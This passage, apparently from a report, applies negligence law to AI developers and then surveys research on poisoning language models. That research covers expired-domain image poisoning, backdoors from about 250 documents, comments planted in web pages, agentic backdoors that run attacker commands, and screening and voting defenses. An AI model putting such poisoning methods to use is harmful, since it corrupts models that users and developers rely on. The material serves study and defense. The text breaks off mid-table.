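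Pennsylvania's highest court reversed the lower courts. The justices reasoned that they did not need to create a new duty because an existing one applied. Under that duty, anyone whose actions create a risk must take reasonable care to protect others from it. UPMC said that it merely possessed the data, but the justices saw collecting it and storing it on an internet-connected system without adequate security as active conduct that put the employees at risk. They also rejected the argument about notification laws, because a duty to report a breach has no bearing on whether a company should have tried to prevent it. According to Ropes & Gray (2019), this was the first time a state supreme court had formally recognized such a duty.

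UPMC also blamed the hackers. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, a careless defendant is usually not liable for harm caused by a third person's crime, unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that the carelessness could give someone an opportunity to commit such a crime. Pennsylvania's courts had applied this exception to the owner of a run-down property after a fire there damaged a neighbor's property, because the run-down condition had encouraged wrongdoing.

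UPMC argued that a crime is not foreseeable just because someone could have imagined it. The lower appeals court had noted that the employees did not allege any specific threat to UPMC, but the justices did not require one. They reasoned that a cybercriminal might exploit the alleged gaps in security, so the theft fell within the risk that UPMC had created. The justices distinguished an earlier ruling that landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from criminals, because in that case the landlord's own conduct had not created the danger.

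### Purely financial loss

The employees had lost only money, which raised another obstacle. Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff often cannot recover for negligence without an injury to a person or property. Courts worry that financial harm can spread almost without limit. In a 1985 Pennsylvania case, a train derailment reduced production at a factory, and workers there sued the railroad for lost wages. The court rejected their claim because it feared lawsuits from every person in the "economic chain". The rule also exists because people with a contract can divide financial risks between themselves, and one of them should not be able to escape the bargain by suing in tort.

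The economic loss rule has defeated negligence claims over stolen data. Thieves took payment card data from BJ's Wholesale Club, the retailer that later settled with the FTC, and Sovereign Bank had to cover fraudulent charges on its customers' cards. The bank sued BJ's for negligence, but the Third Circuit held in 2008 that Pennsylvania's version of the rule barred the claim. UPMC relied on that decision and said that most courts had dismissed negligence claims over data breaches for the same reason.

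The justices in Dittman read the economic loss rule more narrowly. In their view, a plaintiff must sue under the contract if the duty comes only from a contract. If the duty exists independently, as UPMC's duty to handle data carefully did, the plaintiff can recover financial losses in tort, as victims of libel or legal malpractice already can. The rule would still block claims that are really about a broken contract, so UPMC exaggerated when it objected that this reading would exempt every negligence claim. But the duty question does become more important, because a Pennsylvania plaintiff who establishes an independent duty has largely overcome the economic loss rule too. A court in another state may take UPMC's view.

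### Breach and the role of custom

The justices heard Dittman before trial, so they had to assume the allegations were true and did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. A plaintiff who reaches that question has to show what a reasonable company would have done, and other companies' practices are natural evidence of that.

The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit still held them liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of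 new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and would have let the captains hear the reports in time.

Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court makes the final decision, so a company that followed its industry's custom may still lose. Hand gave little guidance on when a whole industry has fallen behind, though he later proposed a formula that weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk. The tug case was easy because an effective, inexpensive safeguard already existed. Without one, the plaintiff must ask a jury to fault an industry for not doing something that perhaps nobody knows how to do.

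Data security often has no single industry custom. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects the same difficulty in lawsuits over AI and thinks courts will look partly to a company's own policies. A plaintiff can use these policies against the company by presenting an ambitious public promise as the level of care the company itself thought necessary. Och advises companies to adopt policies they actually follow.

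### Causation and damage

Even a plaintiff who proves carelessness must connect it to the loss. Nine former employees of the restaurant chain Bojangles sued after a 2024 cyberattack on the company. Only one had found fraudulent charges on a debit card, and that person did not claim to have given Bojangles the card details. Maatman and Riley report that a federal court dismissed the whole case in September 2025 for lack of standing. In the Fourth Circuit case, Richardson likewise gave no weight to one man's increase in spam calls and texts, because he had not alleged that the hackers obtained phone numbers.

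Many people's data has leaked in more than one breach, so a defendant can often suggest another source for the thief's information. The plaintiff also has to show that reasonable security would have prevented the theft. If a company carelessly allowed weak passwords but the hacker got in through a flaw nobody knew about, the carelessness did not cause the loss.

Other claims fail for lack of damage. Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good* reports that a Michigan federal judge rejected a negligence claim over a 2025 incident in which patients complained of more spam calls. A California judge allowed a class action over a breach at the software vendor Accellion, but only for nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes a wrong without measuring a loss. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* says that a new damages expert did not change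 the judge's mind.

Differences between customers' losses can also prevent a class action. Hackers stole the card details of customers of the restaurant chain Chili's and offered the details for sale. Seven years after the breach, a Florida judge refused to let the customers sue as a class because the court would have had to determine, for each customer, whether thieves had misused the card and how much the customer had spent dealing with it. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover such a loss on their own.

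### Why so few cases decide what was reasonable

Maatman and Riley's figures for 2024 and 2025 show that most of the activity in these cases takes place early. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant asks the court to reject the complaint before anyone has proved anything. At class certification, which comes later, the court decides whether the named plaintiffs can represent everyone else.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
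|---|---|---|
| Class actions filed | 1,488 | 1,822 |
| Rulings on motions to dismiss | 265 | 222 |
| Dismissed completely | 103 | 81 |
| Dismissed in part | 68 | 69 |
| Motion denied | 94 | 72 |
| Rulings on class certification | 5 | 3 |
| Certification rulings won by plaintiffs | 2 | 1 |

Maatman and Riley use "data privacy" and "data breach" almost interchangeably, so their totals may include disputes that did not involve hacking. They report that defendants won 67.5% of motions to dismiss in 2025, but they count partial dismissals as wins. At least part of the plaintiffs' case survived in 141 of the 222 rulings, or about 64%.

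A claim's survival at this stage is weak evidence about the quality of a company's security. For example, Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit* reports that a Florida judge let negligence and contract claims go forward over a 2025 breach at Kaplan, an online education company. The negligence claim went forward because the plaintiffs' account, if true, could amount to negligence, not because the judge found that Kaplan had been careless.

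After such a ruling, both sides have good reasons to settle. The company wants to avoid the expense of handing over documents and going to trial, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may not get a class certified. Maatman and Riley think that plaintiffs increasingly file and settle early, while they have little invested, and that companies' willingness to pay encourages more filings. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable tort claims in general settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades.

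A settlement may compensate victims and persuade a company to improve its security, but it produces no ruling on whether the old security was good enough. Courts have written at length about who can sue after a breach, but much less about which safeguards a company needed. Anyone applying the standard to AI developers would therefore find fairly detailed case law on injury and duty, but would have to rely mostly on the FTC's complaints for specific security practices.

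### European law

The European Union puts the duty in a statute. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations that handle personal data to take "appropriate" technical and organizational measures, given the risk, the state of the art and the cost. It covers integrity as well as confidentiality. Another article gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by violations of the regulation. The standard resembles American reasonableness, but the EU Court of Justice has made it easier to enforce.

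In 2019, hackers broke into the computer system of Bulgaria's tax agency and published the personal data of more than 6 million people. One of the people affected sued the agency for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (case C-340/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to manage the risk of a breach, which no organization can eliminate.

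However, the Court required the agency to prove that its security measures were appropriate, rather than requiring the victim to show what was wrong with them. This makes sense when only the agency knows what the measures were. The agency also could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. It had to prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage. Fear of misuse can itself count as damage if the national court finds that the fear is well founded. In the Fourth Circuit, by contrast, worry about future misuse was not enough to give the plaintiffs standing to sue.

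These advantages apply only to violations of data protection law. A misleading programming tutorial generally contains no personal data, so a developer that trains a model on it has not necessarily violated Article 32. If an attacker stole European shoppers' payment details through a faulty app, the shoppers would more naturally bring a GDPR claim against the company that ran the app than against the model's developer. But the case shows that a legislature can adopt a reasonableness standard and still require the defendant to prove that it met the standard.

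### The shoppers' claim against a model developer

In the earlier example, an attacker planted web pages that caused a coding model to leave out a security check, and shoppers lost money through an app that contained the model's code. These shoppers would establish standing more easily than most breach victims, because every U.S. federal court treats stolen money as a concrete injury. App users who lost nothing would have more difficulty. They resemble the 6,332 people in TransUnion whose files contained an error that had not yet reached anyone outside the company.

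The shoppers could also prove the amount of their loss from their bank statements. If their banks refunded them, though, the loss would fall on the banks, which would then face the economic loss rule that defeated Sovereign Bank. That rule would be about as serious for the shoppers as it is for breach victims, and the result would depend on the state. The company that built the app has a contract with the developer, so even a court that followed Dittman would not let it sue in negligence over duties that come only from that contract.

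Duty would be harder to establish than in Dittman, where UPMC had required its own employees to provide sensitive data. The developer held none of the shoppers' data, so they would have to rely on the general duty of care. Training and selling a model is plainly affirmative conduct, but a popular coding model can put the same flaw into thousands of apps, and a court worried about unlimited liability may hesitate to impose a duty.

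The developer could argue, much as UPMC did, that the attacker's crime relieves it of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from AI experts and companies make the misuse of models easier to foresee, and published research on poisoning could likewise make poisoning attacks easier to foresee. But they note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and they expect states to differ over AI.

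To prove carelessness, the shoppers would need to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Under The T.J. Hooper, the developer could not win simply by showing that no competitor screened its data any better. But the tug owners in that case could have bought a radio, so the shoppers would have to show that there was also an affordable way to catch the planted pages.

Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. The shoppers would have to show that the thief exploited this flaw and that the model, rather than a human programmer, wrote the faulty code. They would then have to trace the model's output to the planted pages and show that reasonable screening would have caught them. Och adds that developers update and retrain their models, so it can be difficult to establish even which version produced the code. Breach victims usually learn from a letter which company lost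 their data, but the shoppers might never learn that an AI model was involved.

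## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

The shoppers in the earlier example would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack, which depends largely on how difficult poisoning is. A developer could reasonably ignore an attack that required control of a large part of the web, but would have a much weaker excuse if a few hundred pages were enough. Researchers have tried to measure the difficulty by poisoning image and language models, most of them much smaller than the models companies sell.

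### Planting data in web-scale datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could insert poisoned data in the first place. They examined ten image datasets, most of which pair each image with a caption. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers of these datasets usually distribute only a list of web addresses. Users must download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a stranger can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses.

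For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 of its 408 million pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to gather, so even on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

The team bought six expired domains from each collection and recorded who requested the pictures, without supplying any poisoned ones. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on their own computers, using data in which 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, were altered. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of their attempts.

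Wikipedia had a related weakness. Its volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. A bad edit made just before a copy is created stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten collections, and six adopted file fingerprints to detect changed pictures. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and Nvidia, so at least two large AI companies had employees who understood the danger by early 2023.

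### The 250-document study

Cheap access would matter less if an attacker needed an enormous amount of poisoned data. Early experiments on language models seemed to suggest this, because they measured the poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four attacks on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (essentially a model's weights, whose number is the usual measure of its size). The attacks aimed to make the model produce gibberish, adopt false beliefs, obey harmful requests or reveal its hidden instructions. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after later training had turned the models into chatbots. The gibberish attack lasted even at 0.001%.

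In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% is 10 billion tokens. An attacker would have to write roughly 6 million documents of 1,700 tokens each and get all of them into the dataset. If the required share stayed the same as models grew, the largest developers would be the safest.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The study was by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team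 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the writing had noticeably broken down. The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

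One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. If the pattern holds, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because a bigger dataset offers attackers more places to plant the same number of documents.

The team found a similar pattern with a backdoor that made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and much less on their share of the data. However, the backdoor gradually weakened when training continued on clean text.

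The study does not establish that 250 web pages could produce the poisoned coding model in the earlier example. Its backdoor made models produce gibberish, which does little damage and which users would notice at once. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the result may not extend to larger models or more harmful behavior, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules. The team also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly 40 times as large as the largest one in the experiment.

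It has still become a standard warning. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report cited the result as evidence against the idea that more data dilutes the poison. In the business press, Anand (2026) tells companies in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. "Mislead" is too strong for a model that only produced nonsense, but the FTC has often used public warnings of this kind to argue that a company should have known about a danger. Anthropic would have particular trouble claiming it didn't know, since it helped write the study.

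### Could an attacker get 250 documents into the data?

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, not producing enough of it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. To avoid harming real websites, they planted comments in their own copies of pages from Common Crawl. They then ran these copies through the cleaning software behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models.

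Of the 181,857 pages checked, 3.4% had comments. The planted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures shows that planted text would get through on about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750. By comparison, all of Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

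At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automated posting. The true number could be higher, because some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved copy doesn't reveal, and commercial developers may filter their data differently. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements and found that they would not work, because Common Crawl's saved copy of a page doesn't include the ad text.

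### Whether the effect survives later training

The same team then tested whether such comments would change a model. They trained models on text with planted answers that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behavior. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the models chose the favored company more often than clean models did, by the following number of percentage points:

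| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Pretraining on the poisoned text had a similar effect on models of every size tested, but fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. These results are reassuring for developers, although even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

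A later experiment with a more dangerous backdoor had the opposite result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. This training had three stages, based on worked examples, human preferences and practice tasks that software could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

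In one version of the experiment, the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, which a user might include in a request without knowing about the attack. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request. The largest agent produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of the requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters, the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of requests.

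Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts favors the attacker, and the success rate for a single attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues defend the measure because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That reasoning seems fair for a popular product.

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. On general tests after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so a developer who relied on such tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

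The attack required far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. The 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When the team planted only 2,500, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string, and the team did not test 2,500 documents with the file path. The backdoor could therefore survive with relatively little poison, but 250 documents is not a threshold for every kind of harm.

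The two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether larger models are more vulnerable after later training, perhaps because they tested different kinds of poisoning. Clean training includes plenty of ordinary questions and answers, so it may remove a general preference for one company. It is less likely to include a particular trigger, so the model has little opportunity to unlearn its response to one. If so, the coding model that leaves out a security check only for one software library resembles the trigger case, which is more durable. But its backdoor is more complicated than a fixed command, because the model would have to adapt the insecure code to each customer's program. Hu and colleagues list this kind of attack as an open question.

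### Medical misinformation

Poison can also do harm without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens with false medical information and trained models on the result. These models were more likely than clean ones to repeat medical errors, yet they did equally well on the public benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical models. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, says that AI generated the false material, such as a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia.

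The team also built a way to screen a model's answers using a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software flags claims in an answer that do not match the database. In the team's test, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. NYU Langone says the method works with any model, runs on consumer-grade hardware and checks answers in nearly real time.

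This is a good result for a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to find the poison in the training data. But the method needs a reliable database of facts. Medicine has such databases, but there is no comparable list of correct answers for the many combinations of software a coding assistant has to handle.

The study matters for liability because bad medical advice can cause physical injury, so a patient would avoid the economic loss rule that threatens the shoppers' claim. But the patient would find it even harder to blame an attacker. TechSpot notes that the finding also has implications for the large amount of medical misinformation already online that developers collect by accident. A patient might be able to show that a model learned something false but not that anyone planted it.

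### Poisoning at the fine-tuning stage

Souly and colleagues ran similar experiments on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack required.

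Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach than the open web, so the more likely attacker is a contractor who writes examples, or someone who has infiltrated the contractor. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of such attacks less thoroughly. But the FTC has repeatedly faulted companies for not supervising service providers, and a developer that never checked its contractors' work would be open to the same criticism.

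An attacker can also bypass the developer by altering a finished model. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports an experiment in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in an hour for less than $100. An attacker would still have to persuade other people to use the altered copy. If people used it and were harmed, the original developer could reasonably say that its own data and training had been sound, and a victim might do better to sue whoever supplied or deployed the copy.

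### Attempts outside the laboratory

Some people openly want to poison commercial models. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. The data includes code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the group calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and writes, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the group's members work for major American AI companies.

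Landymore did not know how many websites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the corrupted data, so the launch is evidence of an attempt but doesn't show that any model was damaged. It does make poisoning easier to foresee. The employees in Dittman did not have to point to a specific threat against their employer, whereas a developer that trains on web data today has notice that people have announced plans to poison it.

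A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was probably not training data poisoning, because a search summary can repeat a false post that the software has just retrieved.

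The same uncertainty affects the best-known case of suspected state propaganda, the Pravda network. This large group of websites republishes pro-Russian material in many languages but attracts few human readers, so some researchers suspect that its operators are writing for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Several of the chatbots cited articles from the network, which suggests that they found the articles through a live search. The test showed that propaganda could reach users through chatbots, but it did not show whether any had done so through training.

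Artists have a more defensive motive for poisoning data. Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that can teach an image generator a false association. After training on enough altered pictures of dogs, for example, a model may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The researchers demonstrated this on models they trained themselves, and hoped that the risk would discourage companies from using artists' work without permission. The experiments do not show whether the tool has damaged a commercial image generator.

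Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched two of the image datasets for websites that had changed owners and now supplied different images. The only real match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements. The search dates from 2022 and covered only this method of attack.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose offensive statements were obvious to everyone, is still the clearest public example of outsiders corrupting a commercial system through what it learned. There is no widely known case of planted web pages giving a commercial language model a backdoor. Such a case would be hard to confirm because an investigator would have to find the pages in the developer's training data and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without them. Normally only the developer could do either, and it has little reason to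 publicize the result.

There is also no widely known case of someone harmed by a poisoned model suing its developer, but the first such attack could still be foreseeable. In the HTC case, the FTC alleged no actual attack and relied partly on the existence of similar malware. The published experiments and the open campaigns provide comparable warnings about poisoning, but a plaintiff would still need to identify a fix the developer could have used.

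## How well do the defenses against poisoning work?

Developers can guard against poisoning when they gather data, during training, and after training. Some of these measures are ordinary, inexpensive office security, while others have been tried only in experiments on small models.

### Records, fingerprints and access

A provenance record alone doesn't stop an attack. A record of the planted payment tutorials, for instance, would correctly list the attacker's website as their source. But if the developer later learns that the site was malicious, they can use the record to find and remove everything that came from it.

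Keeping such records is fairly easy for pages that the developer's own crawler collects, but much harder for public datasets that several parties have handled. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor research program run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the outside data and models it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic name their main sources in their public summaries, so they keep at least broad records, but the summaries don't show whether either company could trace an individual document.

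A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different string. A dataset's publisher can list the fingerprint of every picture, and anyone who downloads them can recompute the fingerprints and discard files that don't match. This stops the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, calls the check reliable if the defender has a trusted original copy and uses a strong method such as SHA-256. An attacker may be able to fool older methods such as MD5.

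The fingerprint check takes very little computing, but it can throw away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its fingerprint, so a strict check would have discarded about 62% of the surviving pictures. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but attackers can design pictures to fool them.

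A fingerprint also helps only if somebody checks it. Two of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined had fingerprints before the team's warning, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could check them. Carlini and colleagues have since added a checking option to the tool behind 75% of the download requests they observed.

Ordinary web text usually has no trusted original to compare it with. A fingerprint can show that a page has not changed since someone recorded it, but the attacker's tutorials would pass because they were malicious from the start.

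Waiting before releasing copies can help with sites that volunteers edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have put bad edits into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of English Wikipedia before editors reversed them. If Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied its trusted editors' corrections before release, it would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with about 50% if it waited five minutes. This requires little beyond the day's delay, but it doesn't help against false statements that editors fail to notice.

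Access control limits who can change a dataset after the developer has it. Cinà and colleagues recommend that only trusted people be able to modify or approve training data, and that the developer log what each of them does. These are standard measures against intruders and dishonest employees, and many companies already use them for other sensitive files. They are most useful for fine-tuning data, which relatively few people handle, but they don't stop poison in a web page that the developer chose to copy. Cinà and colleagues also suggest collecting data at varied times and places, so that an attacker cannot easily predict what the developer will take.

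### Limits on sources and duplicates

A developer can limit how much it takes from any one website, but the limit would have to be very low to stop a small attack. If a developer accepts at most 100 documents per site, an attacker needs only three sites to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. The limit would not affect an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages.

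Carlini and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for pictures and captions, trusting a pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many sites. But this rule is hard to apply to text about obscure subjects. The only honest instructions for a little-used software library may be on its maker's own site, so an attacker with ten sites could easily make false instructions look like the consensus.

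Removing duplicates is cheap, and developers commonly do it already because repeated text wastes computing power and makes models more likely to repeat it word for word. It also gives some protection against poisoning. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) attributes backdoors to a kind of memorization, in which a model learns a trigger because it appears repeatedly in the training data. Deleting copied documents therefore defeats an attacker who posts the same page hundreds of times. But the attacker can get around this by using a language model to write hundreds of different pages that share only the trigger, because the developer can't delete every phrase that occurs more than once.

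### Screening documents

Screening uses software to check each document and discard suspicious ones. The software may be a simple word counter, a small classifier trained to recognize bad text, or a language model that rates each document. Developers routinely filter web text for quality, but those filters are designed to catch spam and broken formatting, so a well-written malicious tutorial could score highly.

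Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested screening on several kinds of poisoned fine-tuning data. The easiest to detect was a standard backdoor whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". A word counter and a language model judge each caught every poisoned example. On a clean dataset, the word counter wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples and the judge 7.8%.

The same methods failed against a subtler attack. The researchers had one model write short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts, with a hidden instruction to love a chosen target such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that seemed to hint at the target. The remaining answers looked brief and dull, but models trained on them began naming the target when asked about their favorites. No screening method in the main tests caught more than 6% of these examples, even when the researchers told the judge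 exactly how the attack worked.

The researchers also tried having another model paraphrase every answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the table shows the share of test questions on which the trained model named the target. The first column is for comparison, where they removed only a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Random removal | Judge that knew the attack | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
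| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing reduced the effect somewhat, especially for Stalin, but most of it remained. Models trained on clean data almost never named the targets.

This is a serious problem for a developer that buys fine-tuning data from a dishonest supplier. It is less relevant to planted web pages, because Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, which an outsider can rarely make large. In their main tests, every example was poisoned. The attack planted a preference, and they did not test whether it could make a model write bad code.

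The tutorials in the payment example are easier to catch because their flaw is visible in the code. A judge could check whether each code sample confirms the server's identity. It would also flag tutorials by careless programmers with no bad intent, but discarding those would improve the model. However, the judge needs to know what to look for, and an attacker can choose a mistake that few reviewers think of.

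Language models have made this kind of reading practical. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied training in which many computers contribute sample answers, some of them malicious. In its tests, a judge model with 14 billion parameters was sufficient regardless of the size of the model being trained. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to learn from it. Reading an entire dataset with a judge of that size would therefore take roughly 5% of the computing needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on it. The developer could reduce that share by screening documents with a small classifier first and sending only the doubtful ones to the judge.

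Developers can tolerate many false alarms because they can discard flagged documents without reviewing them. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens might contain about 6 billion documents, and a judge with a 7.8% false alarm rate would wrongly flag more than 450 million. That is too many to review by hand, but the filters behind the open Dolma 3 dataset already reject a far larger share. The main loss would be in narrow subjects, where a false alarm might remove the only good explanation.

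### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Screening can miss documents, so some researchers have looked for ways to train a model that a few bad examples cannot corrupt. One method with a mathematical guarantee, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), splits the training data into *k* parts and trains a separate model on each. All *k* models vote on how to classify a picture, and the method uses the most common answer. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding one example never moves the others.

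The guarantee follows from counting. Each added example goes into one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. If *n*₁ models vote for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up, then the result cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples, *r*, satisfies

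*r* ≤ (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2.

Suppose 900 of 1,200 models say "stop sign" and 200 say "speed limit". The lead is 700, so no set of 350 added examples can change the answer if ties go to "stop sign". If ties go to the runner-up, the exact theorem subtracts one vote from the lead, which lowers the limit to 349 examples. The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. The guaranteed answer is the one that clean data would have given, which may still be wrong.

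A guarantee against 250 poisoned examples requires the winning answer to lead by about 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models, and exactly 500 would be enough only if they all agreed. If 70% of the models usually vote for the winner and 30% for the runner-up, the developer needs 1,250 models.

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of added or removed training examples that the method could provably withstand on at least half of the test pictures.

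| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
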